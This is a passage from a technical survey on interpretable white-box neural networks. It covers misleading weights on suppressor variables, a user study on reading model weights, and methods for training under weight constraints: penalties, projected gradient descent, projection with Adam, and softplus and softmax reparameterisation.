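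They correct for this by subtracting the scores obtained with random outcomes from the real ones. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, still scores high after this correction, while the score for TP53, a gene with many functions, falls below zero. They also trained P-NET on four different cancers. The correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Much of the original agreement therefore came from the network's wiring rather than the disease.

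In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the known biological connections in 15 pathway-based models with random ones, keeping the networks equally sparse. The random versions predicted significantly better in three cases and about equally well in the rest. In one model, 21 of the 100 most important features were known tumour-related genes, compared with 20 in its random version.

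So a network can predict well and find the right genes even if the pathway names on its hidden neurons are meaningless. Caranzano and colleagues suspect that the neurons may combine several unrelated signals. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, though. The 2025 review describes an experiment by Pedersen and colleagues in which random connections clearly made P-NET less accurate. That result shows that the biological wiring helps with prediction, but not that each neuron represents the pathway it is named after.

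### A large weight on an irrelevant input

A weight can be admissible, unique and stable without measuring what its name suggests. The standard example is the weight on a suppressor variable, an input that has no relation to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a sensor that picks up a brain signal $s$ mixed with interference $d$ from the heartbeat, so that $x_1=s+d$. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat, so $x_2=d$. Let $s$ be 1 or −1 and $d$ be 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common:

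| Signal $s$ | Heartbeat $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Best free weights: $x_1-x_2$ | Best non-negative weights: $0.2\,x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.6 |

Without a constraint, the best weights are 1 and −1, and they recover the signal exactly. The second sensor reads 2 half the time and −2 half the time, whatever the signal is, so a reader who takes the size of a weight as a sign of relevance would wrongly conclude that both sensors detect the signal equally well.

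Requiring non-negative weights removes the misleading weight. The mean squared error is

$$(w_1-1)^2+4\,(w_1+w_2)^2,$$

so any positive $w_2$ only makes things worse, and the best choice is $w_2=0$ and $w_1=0.2$. The second sensor now has a weight of zero, as it should if weights measure relevance. The price is an error of 0.8 instead of 0, when a network that always outputs 0 would have an error of 1. The sign of the output matches the signal in only half the cases, and moving the threshold can raise that to three quarters at most.

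The constraint excluded this suppressor only because its weight was negative. If the second sensor is connected the other way round, so that it records $-d$, the best weights become 1 and 1. These weights are non-negative and fit perfectly, but half of the total weight is on an input unrelated to the signal. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, uses an equivalent example to explain why its weights need converting before interpretation.

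A channel with no information about the class can get more than half the weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first of two channels differs between two classes, the second has the same average in both, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives both channels positive weights, but the second gets twice the weight of the first, or 67% of the total. Including the second channel improves prediction, raising the correlation between the output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

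*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical version. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees the weight on sex may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk.

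Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the weight is supposed to measure. The weight of −1 in the heartbeat example describes the model accurately, because raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1. It misleads only as a measure of how closely the input is related to the target. Wilming and colleagues argue that an input should be called important only if it is statistically related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that an expert can't reject a model merely because it gives weight to an input that looks irrelevant, since the model may be using that input to remove noise.

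Haufe and colleagues offer a simple remedy for linear models, which is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the unconstrained output equals $s$, so the covariances are 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. Ordinary weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal, and weights trained with a penalty that pushes them to zero had a correlation of 0.65. The covariances that replaced them had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

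Haufe and colleagues explain that a model with few non-zero weights may still extract a signal present in many channels, so the sparse weights a penalty produces can be harder to interpret than they look. If designers believe that a signal appears in only a few places, they should constrain the values converted from the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

The same check can be applied to a white-box network whose last layer is a weighted sum of detectors, with the detectors' outputs as the inputs. It is harder to apply to non-linear parts. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) approximate the model around a single example with a linear one, then convert the linear model's weights. This reduced false attributions on a benchmark of non-linear tasks, but it is a post hoc explanation, which white-box designers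 had hoped to avoid.

### People may not use a correct reading well

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models almost always made the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

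People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because of its large weight on bathrooms. Seeing that weight should have helped people to notice the problem. In the first two experiments it did the opposite:

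| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Effect of visible weights on correcting the excessive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning, and there was no significant difference with it |

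Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment, which is consistent with the warning's success. They add that the eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to account for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, and that participants may have thought this was an error. A non-negativity constraint would remove that source of confusion but could make the predictions worse, as it did in the heartbeat example.

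These results come from laypeople doing one task, and experts who work with a model every day may do better. The researchers, for example, designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box. Readable weights therefore helped them find a fault, even though the same weights hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment. *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence on the reader into its theory of GENEOs, where each observer assigns a complexity to every building block and two observers may disagree about how complex the same model is.

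### Why constrain the weights at all

A defender of constraints can accept all these counterexamples and still argue that a constraint is necessary for interpreting a weight, even if it isn't sufficient. A weight of −0.3 can't be a share, however stable it is and however carefully people read it. Constraints do seem necessary for reading weights as shares, radii or logical weights, but not for every interpretation. In an ordinary linear model, an unconstrained weight measures the effect of an input on the output.

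Some constraints also do more than keep a value within its allowed set. Ji and colleagues describe SENN, a network that computes a separate coefficient for each input and requires it to approximate the slope of the output with respect to that input. This ties the coefficient to the quantity it is supposed to measure, if that quantity is the input's influence on the output and not its relation to the target.

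Constraints also make a reading checkable. Without a fixed scale, the rescaling symmetry makes it pointless to compare a weight between training runs. If the detectors have a fixed scale and the weights are shares, an analyst can compare runs directly or convert the shares into covariances. The analyst can also remove a detector and measure the effect, much as researchers have tested single weights in sparse transformers. With these constraints, if the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3 and 0.7 in the next, the difference is real and a good reason to look for duplicate inputs.

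## What a fixed penalty achieves and where it fails

The simplest way to train under a constraint is to add a fixed penalty to the loss, a term with a constant coefficient $\rho$ that raises the loss when the weights violate the constraint. Gradient training then minimizes the total as it would any other loss. Whether the trained weights satisfy the constraint depends on the shape of the penalty and the size of $\rho$.

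### Linear and quadratic penalties

Suppose that a weight $w$ must be non-negative, that the data would set it to −0.3, and that the loss is $\tfrac12(w+0.3)^2$. A linear penalty, $\rho\max(0,-w)$, grows in proportion to the violation. A quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\max(0,-w)^2$, grows with its square. They lead to different weights:

| Coefficient $\rho$ | Weight with the linear penalty | Weight with the quadratic penalty |
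|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.273 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.231 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.150 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.027 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.003 |

At $w=0$ the loss has a slope of 0.3, so moving $w$ slightly below zero lowers the loss by 0.3 per unit. The linear penalty adds $\rho$ per unit, so once $\rho$ reaches 0.3, a negative weight no longer reduces the total. That threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

The quadratic penalty charges almost nothing for a tiny violation, so a slightly negative weight always gives a lower total than zero does. The total is smallest where $w+0.3+\rho w=0$, which gives

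$$w=-\frac{0.3}{1+\rho}.$$

This approaches 0 as $\rho$ grows but never reaches it.

The same thing happens with the two detectors whose shares should sum to 1. With the quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, the sum exceeds 1 by $0.3/(1+2\rho)$, which is 0.1 for $\rho=1$, 0.014 for $\rho=10$ and 0.0015 for $\rho=100$. Reducing the excess to 0.001 requires a $\rho$ of about 150. The linear penalty $\rho\,|w_1+w_2-1|$ gives the best feasible shares, 0.75 and 0.25, once $\rho$ reaches the multiplier of 0.15.

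Nocedal and Wright show in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Numerical Optimization*, that a quadratic penalty generally leaves a violation of roughly the multiplier divided by the coefficient. They also prove that no smooth penalty can avoid this. A smooth penalty is flat where the violation is zero, so it can't offset the slope of the loss there. A linear penalty can, because it has a corner there. This explains why Ayinde and Zurada found so many slightly negative weights in networks trained with a quadratic penalty.

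A linear penalty needs a coefficient above the largest constraint multiplier, which the designer doesn't know before training. The multipliers also scale with the loss. If a programmer sums the loss over 1,000 examples instead of averaging it, the threshold of 0.3 becomes 300.

### Why large coefficients slow training

Choosing a huge coefficient to avoid the guesswork makes the total loss harder to minimize. In the two-share example, with a quadratic penalty and $\rho=100$, the total loss curves 201 times as sharply when both weights rise together as when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. A step size that suits one direction is therefore far too large or too small for the other.

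Steps of half the gradient worked well without a penalty. With the penalty, the first such step takes the weights from $(0,0)$ to $(50.45, 50.2)$, and the next takes them to nearly −5,000 each. Steps of 0.005 times the gradient are safe, and the first one takes the weights to $(0.5045, 0.502)$, which sum to close to 1. But the difference between the weights, which should end at 0.5, takes about 140 steps to get halfway there. The weights are then about $(0.63, 0.38)$ and the violation is already close to its final value, so a small violation doesn't mean that training has finished.

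The condition number is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. In the lecture slides *Penalty methods for constrained optimization problems*, Cartis explains that for a quadratic penalty it grows in proportion to the coefficient. Newton's method, which uses the curvature to choose each step, can get around this if its equations are rearranged. But it has to solve for every weight at once, which is practical for a white-box network with a dozen parameters but not for one with millions.

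A linear penalty doesn't add curvature, but its corner at zero can keep the weight from settling at the minimum. In the one-weight example with $\rho=1$, the slope of the total is 0.3 just above zero and −0.7 just below it. With steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the weight keeps jumping between about −0.03 and 0.07. With $\rho=100$, a single jump can be almost 10. The minimum is exactly at 0, as it should be, but ordinary training only reaches it if the steps shrink over time or the program treats the corner specially.

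The classical remedy is to start with a small coefficient and raise it in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. Nocedal and Wright suggest multiplying the coefficient by 1.5 when the last stage was hard to solve and by 10 when it was easy. They also warn that the penalized problem may have no solution if the coefficient is too small. For example, minimizing $-5x_1^2+x_2^2$ subject to $x_1=1$ has the single solution $(1,0)$. But with a quadratic penalty and a coefficient below 10, the sum of the loss and penalty falls without limit as $x_1$ grows, because the loss falls faster than the penalty rises.

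Lavado and colleagues encountered this trade-off in GENEOnet, a white-box network built from GENEOs whose parameters must be non-negative to be interpretable. A fixed penalty kept the parameters non-negative throughout training, but only with a large coefficient. The researchers suspect that the large coefficient made training prioritize fitting the data less.

### Weighted sums, and a problem they can't solve

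The penalties discussed so far are zero inside the feasible set. Many penalties in deep learning instead add a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity to the loss, even when that quantity is within its limit. Ramirez and colleagues call this fixed weighted-sum penalization and argue that it is the wrong default for requirements that must be met.

The difference is large even for one weight. A weighted sum for the non-negative weight is

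$$\tfrac12(w+0.3)^2-c\,w,$$

which keeps rewarding a larger $w$ after it has become positive. The minimum is at $w=c-0.3$, so a coefficient of 0.2 gives −0.1, 0.3 gives 0, and 1 gives 0.7. Only one coefficient is right, whereas the linear penalty on the violation works for every coefficient from 0.3 upwards.

In a convex problem whose constraints have multipliers, those multipliers are correct penalty coefficients. A non-convex problem may have no correct coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the answer is the largest feasible $x$, because $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises. That is $\pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.866.

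The weighted sum is $\cos x+c\sin x$. It equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$, and it is concave in between, so the minimum is always at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and the constraint fails. Setting $c$ to the multiplier, 0.577, therefore also violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible cosine.

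A penalty on the violation does solve this problem. With the term $2\max(0,\sin x-0.5)$, the total is lowest at $\pi/6$, where it is 0.866, and it is 1 at both ends. Ramirez and colleagues say in a footnote that their critique doesn't apply to classical penalties of this kind.

That exemption matters for white-box networks, where many penalties measure violation. A penalty on negative weights is zero once every weight is non-negative, and the orthogonality penalty $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ is zero when $W^\top W=I$. The cosine example does not apply to these penalties, whose difficulties are instead violations that remain, slow training and the choice of a coefficient. It does apply to sparsity penalties. A penalty on the number of connections, or on the sum of the absolute weights, continues after the network has met its limit, so the training objective is a weighted sum.

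### The cost of finding a coefficient

Sparsity is also where the cost of tuning is easiest to see. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They added a charge on the active fraction and searched for a coefficient, beginning with a very low and a very high one and then repeatedly trying a value in between:

| Run | Coefficient | Active weights | Training accuracy |
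|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Seven runs were needed to come within one percentage point of the target, which a constrained method can reach in one. But they were needed only to get a network close to the limit. The second run already satisfied the limit, with the same training accuracy as the first, while the last run slightly exceeded it. Ramirez and colleagues write that making a network sparser than required hurts performance. This is plausible for harder tasks, but these training accuracies don't show it.

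Finding the right coefficient can be harder in larger networks. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer image classifier with a similar penalty. More than 80% of the network stayed active as the coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. A designer who wanted 60% would have had to find a narrow range of coefficients in between. When the researchers specified the percentage as a constraint instead, the network consistently ended close to it.

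Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a problem small enough for a full sweep. The task was to separate 400 points, half in each class, with a linear classifier while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. Without this constraint, the average is about 50% and the accuracy is 99.75%, so the constraint conflicts with the data.

One experiment tested 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as the coefficient of a weighted sum and then as the dual step size of a constrained method. The dual step size sets how quickly the method raises or lowers its multiplier in response to violation. Fifteen of the step sizes met the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five were zero or too small for the multiplier to grow in time.

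None of the coefficients met the target. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability of 54%. The next value, 2.15, gave an average probability of 75%, but accuracy was only 74%. With still larger coefficients, the classifier assigned nearly everything to the favoured class, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

The ten-point gap in accuracy is partly due to the coarse grid of coefficients, since the less accurate classifier also overshot the requirement by five points. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the coefficients tested, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a coefficient that works. They argue that useful step sizes cover a much wider range than useful coefficients do.

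They did not test a linear penalty on the shortfall below 70%. By Nocedal and Wright's theorem, the constrained solution should be a local minimum for any coefficient above 1.83, which includes six of the 20 values. That would still be fewer than 15, and training would have to handle the penalty's corner at 70%, where its slope changes abruptly. But it suggests that much of the weighted sum's trouble comes from penalizing the wrong quantity.

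Adjusting a multiplier adds little to the time a run takes. In Ramirez and colleagues' timings, the median over five runs rose by 5.2% in the probability experiment, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, and by 1.6% in the sparsity experiment, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. These differences are about the same size as the variation between runs, and both are far smaller than the time needed to train a network seven times.

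Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a weighted sum makes it easier to relax or obscure a requirement for a small gain in performance, because the sum doesn't contain the target and someone has to compare the finished network with it afterwards. They offer no experiment on this, and shares are simple to check. But a team that gets a total of 1.014 after a long training run could easily decide that this is close enough.

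### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues would use penalties for mere preferences. They also concede that penalties are easy to add to existing training programs and often give adequate results, but they argue that an adequate trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.

Two other objections are weaker for constraints on a network's weights than for constraints on its behaviour. One is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, partly because each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the violation. The program can calculate exactly whether the shares sum to 1 at every step, because this depends only on the weights, although a non-convex loss can still make training unstable. The other objection is that a network may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. The weights are fixed after training, so a non-negative weight stays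 non-negative on new data.

The experiments least favourable to hard constraints applied them to a network's outputs. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) trained a network to estimate the positions of 17 joints from pictures of people walking. They required the predicted bodies to be symmetrical, for example with left and right forearms of equal length. For the soft version, they added a quadratic penalty. For the hard version, they replaced the constraints with linear approximations at each step and solved a large system of equations to satisfy those approximations.

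They expected the hard version to work better, but the best results came from combining the penalty with Adam, a form of gradient training that adapts the step size for each weight. The hard version was 10 to 100 times slower on average and did not satisfy the constraints perfectly even on the training images. Adam also worked with large coefficients, so choosing one was fairly easy. However, it may not remove the slowdown in the two-share example, because the sharp and gentle directions both involve the two weights equally.

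Márquez-Neila and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of constraints. With six for every image, there were too many to impose at once, so each step used only some of them and could undo the work of earlier steps. Constraints from similar images were also nearly identical. Two almost parallel lines may cross far away, so a step that tries to satisfy both can land far from either constraint. The penalty also did much better when they reproduced the problem in an artificial task with a million variables and 200 slightly incompatible constraints, 20 of them active at a time.

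Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) found in *Constrained deep networks* that adjusting multipliers can do worse than a fixed penalty. Their network had to outline a circle in an image, given limits on the circle's size and position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap with the true circle, standard multiplier updates scored 0.005 and a penalty scored 0.712. On prostate scans with many more constraints, both methods scored 0.

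They attribute part of the penalty's trouble to its being flat inside the feasible set. A training step can break a constraint that the network already satisfies, so fixing one constraint can repeatedly break another. Their alternative, a modified logarithmic barrier, pushes the network away from the boundary before it gets there, and pushes harder the closer it gets. Outside the set, the barrier becomes a linear penalty whose slope $t$ rises during training. This method scored 0.945 on the circles and 0.813 on the scans.

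For the weight that the data would set to −0.3, the barrier with $t=100$ gives about 0.03, which is valid but slightly larger than necessary. A quadratic penalty with $\rho=100$ gives −0.003, which is closer to the best valid value but is invalid.

Márquez-Neila and colleagues thought that constraints on the weights themselves "rarely, if ever" make sense in deep learning, apart from normalization. White-box networks are an exception. They avoid the problem that made hard constraints fail in the pose experiment, because their constraints don't change from one image to the next and are usually few enough for training to apply them all at every step.

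## Projection and reparameterisation: staying inside the set at every step

Projection and reparameterisation keep the weights inside the feasible set throughout training, whereas penalties only discourage them from leaving it. Neither method requires choosing a penalty coefficient. Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest feasible point. Reparameterisation calculates the weights from unrestricted numbers, using a formula whose output is always feasible.

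### Projected gradient descent

Write $P(z)$ for the feasible point nearest to $z$, and $\eta$ for the step size. Each step of projected gradient descent is

$$w\leftarrow P\big(w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)\big).$$

For the two detectors, we start again from $(0,0)$ with steps half the size of the gradient. The first step leads to $(0.45, 0.2)$, which projects to the nearest valid shares, $(0.625, 0.375)$. The second leads to $(0.7625, 0.3875)$, which projects to $(0.6875, 0.3125)$. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the best feasible point, $(0.75, 0.25)$.

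Training without the constraint and projecting once at the end finds the best feasible point here only because the loss rises equally fast in every direction. Suppose instead that the loss weights squared errors in $w_2$ nine times as heavily, so that it is $\tfrac12(w_1-0.9)^2+\tfrac92(w_2-0.4)^2$. The best feasible point is now $(0.63, 0.37)$, with a loss of 0.0405. Projecting $(0.9, 0.4)$ at the end still gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, where the loss is 0.1125. Projecting after every step converges to the better point if the steps are small enough.

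### The nearest point in each set

| Feasible set | How to find the nearest point | Example | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Replace negative weights with 0 | $(1.2,-0.4)$ becomes $(1.2, 0)$ | Yes |
| Interval from 0.01 to 5 | Replace a value outside with the nearer limit | −1 becomes 0.01 | Yes |
| Simplex | Subtract a common amount, then replace negative entries with 0 | $(0.9, 0.4)$ becomes $(0.75, 0.25)$ | Yes |
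| At most two non-zero weights | Keep the two largest magnitudes | $(0.5,-0.8,0.1)$ becomes $(0.5,-0.8,0)$ | No |
| Integers from −5 to 5 | Round, then apply the limits | 1.4 becomes 1, and 6.3 becomes 5 | No |
| Orthogonal, unit-length directions | Set every singular value to 1 | $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | No |

Angles are an exception to clipping. Replacing 370° with 360° would turn the detector by 10°, while subtracting 360° leaves it as it was.

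The hard part of projecting onto the simplex is finding the common amount to subtract from each entry before setting negative entries to 0. For $(0.9, 0.4)$ it is 0.15, the same as the sum constraint's multiplier. The entries of $(1.2, -0.4)$ sum to 0.8, so the sum constraint alone would add 0.1 to each and give $(1.3, -0.3)$, but replacing −0.3 with 0 would leave a total of 1.3. The second share has to be 0, so the first must be 1. The right amount to subtract is therefore 0.2, which gives $(1, -0.6)$ and, after clipping, $(1, 0)$.

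Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of a general procedure. Sort the $D$ entries from largest to smallest as $u_1,\dots,u_D$, and find the largest $j$ for which

$$u_j+\frac1j\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{j}u_i\Big)>0.$$

This $j$ is the number of shares that stay positive, and the amount to subtract is $(s_j - 1)/j$, where $s_j$ is the sum of the $j$ largest entries. Sorting takes most of the time, so the computation is fast even with thousands of shares.

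When the directions must be orthogonal, the projection uses the singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors, the singular values. The nearest orthogonal matrix is $UV^\top$. In the table's example the singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and setting both to 1 turns each direction 31° away from the other. If two directions are identical, one singular value is zero and the nearest orthogonal matrix isn't unique.

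### Why convexity matters

A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of integers is not convex, because 1.5 lies between 1 and 2. The set of weight pairs with at most one non-zero entry is not convex either, because $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. It becomes convex if the designer fixes in advance which weights are zero.

The monograph *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) proves that projecting onto a convex set never moves a point farther from any feasible point. The solution is feasible, so the projection can't undo the gradient step's progress towards it. If the loss is also convex and well behaved, projected gradient descent reaches the best feasible point. A deep network's loss is non-convex, so training may settle on a worse solution, but the weights still satisfy the constraints.

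With a non-convex set, projection can trap training at weights that are not the best allowed. Suppose the best unconstrained weights are $(0.9, 1)$, the loss is half the squared distance from them, and only one weight may be non-zero. The best allowed weights are $(0, 1)$, with a loss of 0.405. Starting from $(0.9, 0)$, where the loss is 0.5, a gradient step with learning rate 0.5 leads to $(0.9, 0.5)$. Projection keeps the larger entry and returns the weights to $(0.9, 0)$, so every later step repeats the same cycle.

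Rounding does this even more easily. Suppose a weight is 1, its best fit is 2.3, and each step is a tenth of the gradient. The step moves the weight to 1.13, and rounding returns it to 1. This is one reason to keep an unrounded copy of the weights during training, as ADMM does by applying these projections to a second copy.

There may also be more than one nearest point. *Accelerated projected gradient algorithms for sparsity constrained optimization problems* (2022) notes that this can happen under a limit on the number of non-zero weights, for example when two weights tie for the last non-zero position. It describes the feasible set as a collection of flat pieces, one for each choice of non-zero positions. Each piece is convex, so the difficulty is choosing among them. Finding the best piece is computationally intractable in general, but the monograph gives conditions on the data under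 which projected gradient descent provably finds it.

### Projecting after an Adam step

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size. This changes the direction of the step, and an ordinary projection doesn't account for the change.

*ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that an optimiser can get stuck when a projection follows each step. Its example minimises $-2x_1-x_2$ subject to $|x_1+x_2|\le1$, starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$. In the special case it analyses, each step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it adds the same amount to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the projection then subtracts that amount from both. The point stays at $(0.5, 0.5)$, although moving to $(0.6, 0.4)$ would lower the loss from −1.5 to −1.6.

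The two-detector network has the same problem. At shares of $(0.65, 0.35)$, the slopes of the loss are −0.25 and −0.05. A sign-based step of 0.01 moves the shares to $(0.66, 0.36)$, and the projection returns them to $(0.65, 0.35)$. Training can stall like this at every pair of shares between $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, so a detector could end up with a share of 60% or 90% depending on where training started. Adam takes such steps whenever the gradient stays constant, because the average gradient and its typical size are then equal in magnitude. In practice the gradient varies between batches, which may shift the weights, but they settle where the rescaled slopes balance instead of the true ones.

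The remedy is to measure distance in a way that matches Adam's rescaling. If Adam divides the gradient of weight $i$ by $s_i$, the projection should minimize

$$\sum_i s_i\,(x_i-z_i)^2$$

over feasible points $x$, where $z$ is the result of the step. In the example $s$ is $(0.25, 0.05)$. The excess of 0.02 now comes mostly from the second share, and the result is about $(0.657, 0.343)$, which is closer to the right answer. A lemma in *Adapt or Forget* (2026) shows that for convex sets this kind of projection has the correct resting points and no others. *Proximal Adam* (2019) warns that results from the ordinary projection are "feasible but not optimal", and reaches the matching one by repeating ordinary projections within each step.

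Many programs use the ordinary projection anyway. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) calls constrained training with Adam "a purely heuristic endeavour", partly because it was unclear which distance to use. The theory has improved since, but *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization and linear convergence* (2026) still describes it as less complete than the theory of ordinary projected training.

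How much this mismatch matters depends on the constraint set. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that Adam can push a step off a constraint surface even when the gradient runs along it, and that the step lands further off when Adam's rescaling is more uneven. The mismatch disappears for non-negative weights and intervals because each weight has its own limits. The nearest allowed value is then the same however the program weights the distances, so clipping after an Adam step is correct. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) restricts how far a language model's weights may move during editing. Its limit on each weight's change can safely be combined with Adam in this way, but its limit on the total distance cannot.

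### Softplus and softmax

Reparameterisation avoids projection altogether. To keep a weight non-negative, the program can train an unrestricted number $u$ and set

$$w=\log(1+e^u),$$

a function called softplus. A value of $u=0$ gives a weight of 0.693, and $u=-5$ gives 0.0067. For shares, the usual choice is softmax:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

The shares are 0.75 and 0.25 when $u_1-u_2=\log 3$, or about 1.1. Adding the same number to every $u_i$ does not change the shares, so only the shares have a meaning, not the individual trained $u_i$.

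Neither function can return exactly zero. Projection turns $(1.2, -0.4)$ into $(1, 0)$, but softmax would need an infinite difference between $u_1$ and $u_2$ to give the same result. A difference of 10 gives a second share of about 0.00005. A share that small hardly matters to someone reading shares, but it matters if a zero is supposed to mean that a connection doesn't exist.

The gradient also shrinks near the boundary. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026) explains that softplus multiplies the gradient by a factor that shrinks exponentially as $u$ becomes more negative. Suppose a weight is 0.01, the loss falls by 1 per unit increase in the weight, and the step size is 0.1. Projected gradient descent raises the weight by 0.1. With softplus, the weight rises by only 0.00001, because a factor of about 0.01 applies both to the gradient of $u$ and to the effect of $u$ on the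 weight. In softmax the corresponding factor is $w_i(1-w_i)$, which is 0.19 for a share of 0.75 and 0.001 for a share of 0.999.

Adam removes much of this delay because it divides out the size of the gradient. With a steady gradient and a step size of 0.025, softplus still takes about 94 steps to raise a weight from 0.01 to 0.1, compared with four for clipping.

The formula $w=u^2$ can return zero, but its slope there is also zero, so a weight at zero stays there even if increasing it would reduce the loss. Zimmermann and Loho compared softplus, exponential, square and ReLU for their non-negative networks, and ReLU gave the best test accuracy. They started from positive values, which helps because ReLU has zero gradient when $u$ is negative. Clipping also turns negative values into zero, but it resets the stored number itself, so the weight can leave zero at the next step.

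### Why a materials model uses softplus

In *CANN–EUCLID*, Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck (2026) use softplus in constitutive networks, which describe how materials such as soft tissue resist deformation. The network outputs the energy stored in the material as a sum of up to 16 recognizable terms, each with an inner and an outer weight. If all the weights are non-negative, the energy function is polyconvex, a mathematical condition that engineers use to guarantee that their equations for a deformed body have a solution.

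The researchers considered imposing the signs directly but judged constrained optimisation "inconvenient", since they used standard optimisers such as Adam and their loss was already complicated. This isn't a strong argument against clipping, which takes one line of code and works correctly with Adam. But softplus does have an advantage with their loss, which includes a sparsity penalty proportional to the fourth root of each term's combined weight. The slope of a fourth root becomes infinite at zero, and at a weight of 0.0001 it is 250. Softplus's own slope at that weight is about 0.0001, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is a manageable 0.025, while a weight clipped to exactly zero would have no usable gradient.

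Because softplus never reaches zero, Alheit and colleagues have to remove terms by hand. They train for 4,000 epochs without the sparsity penalty and then 4,000 with it. Then they delete every term whose average share of the energy is below 0.0001, and train the remaining terms for another 4,000 epochs without the penalty. The final set of terms therefore depends on this cut-off as well as on the training.

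### The Cayley transform and xNN

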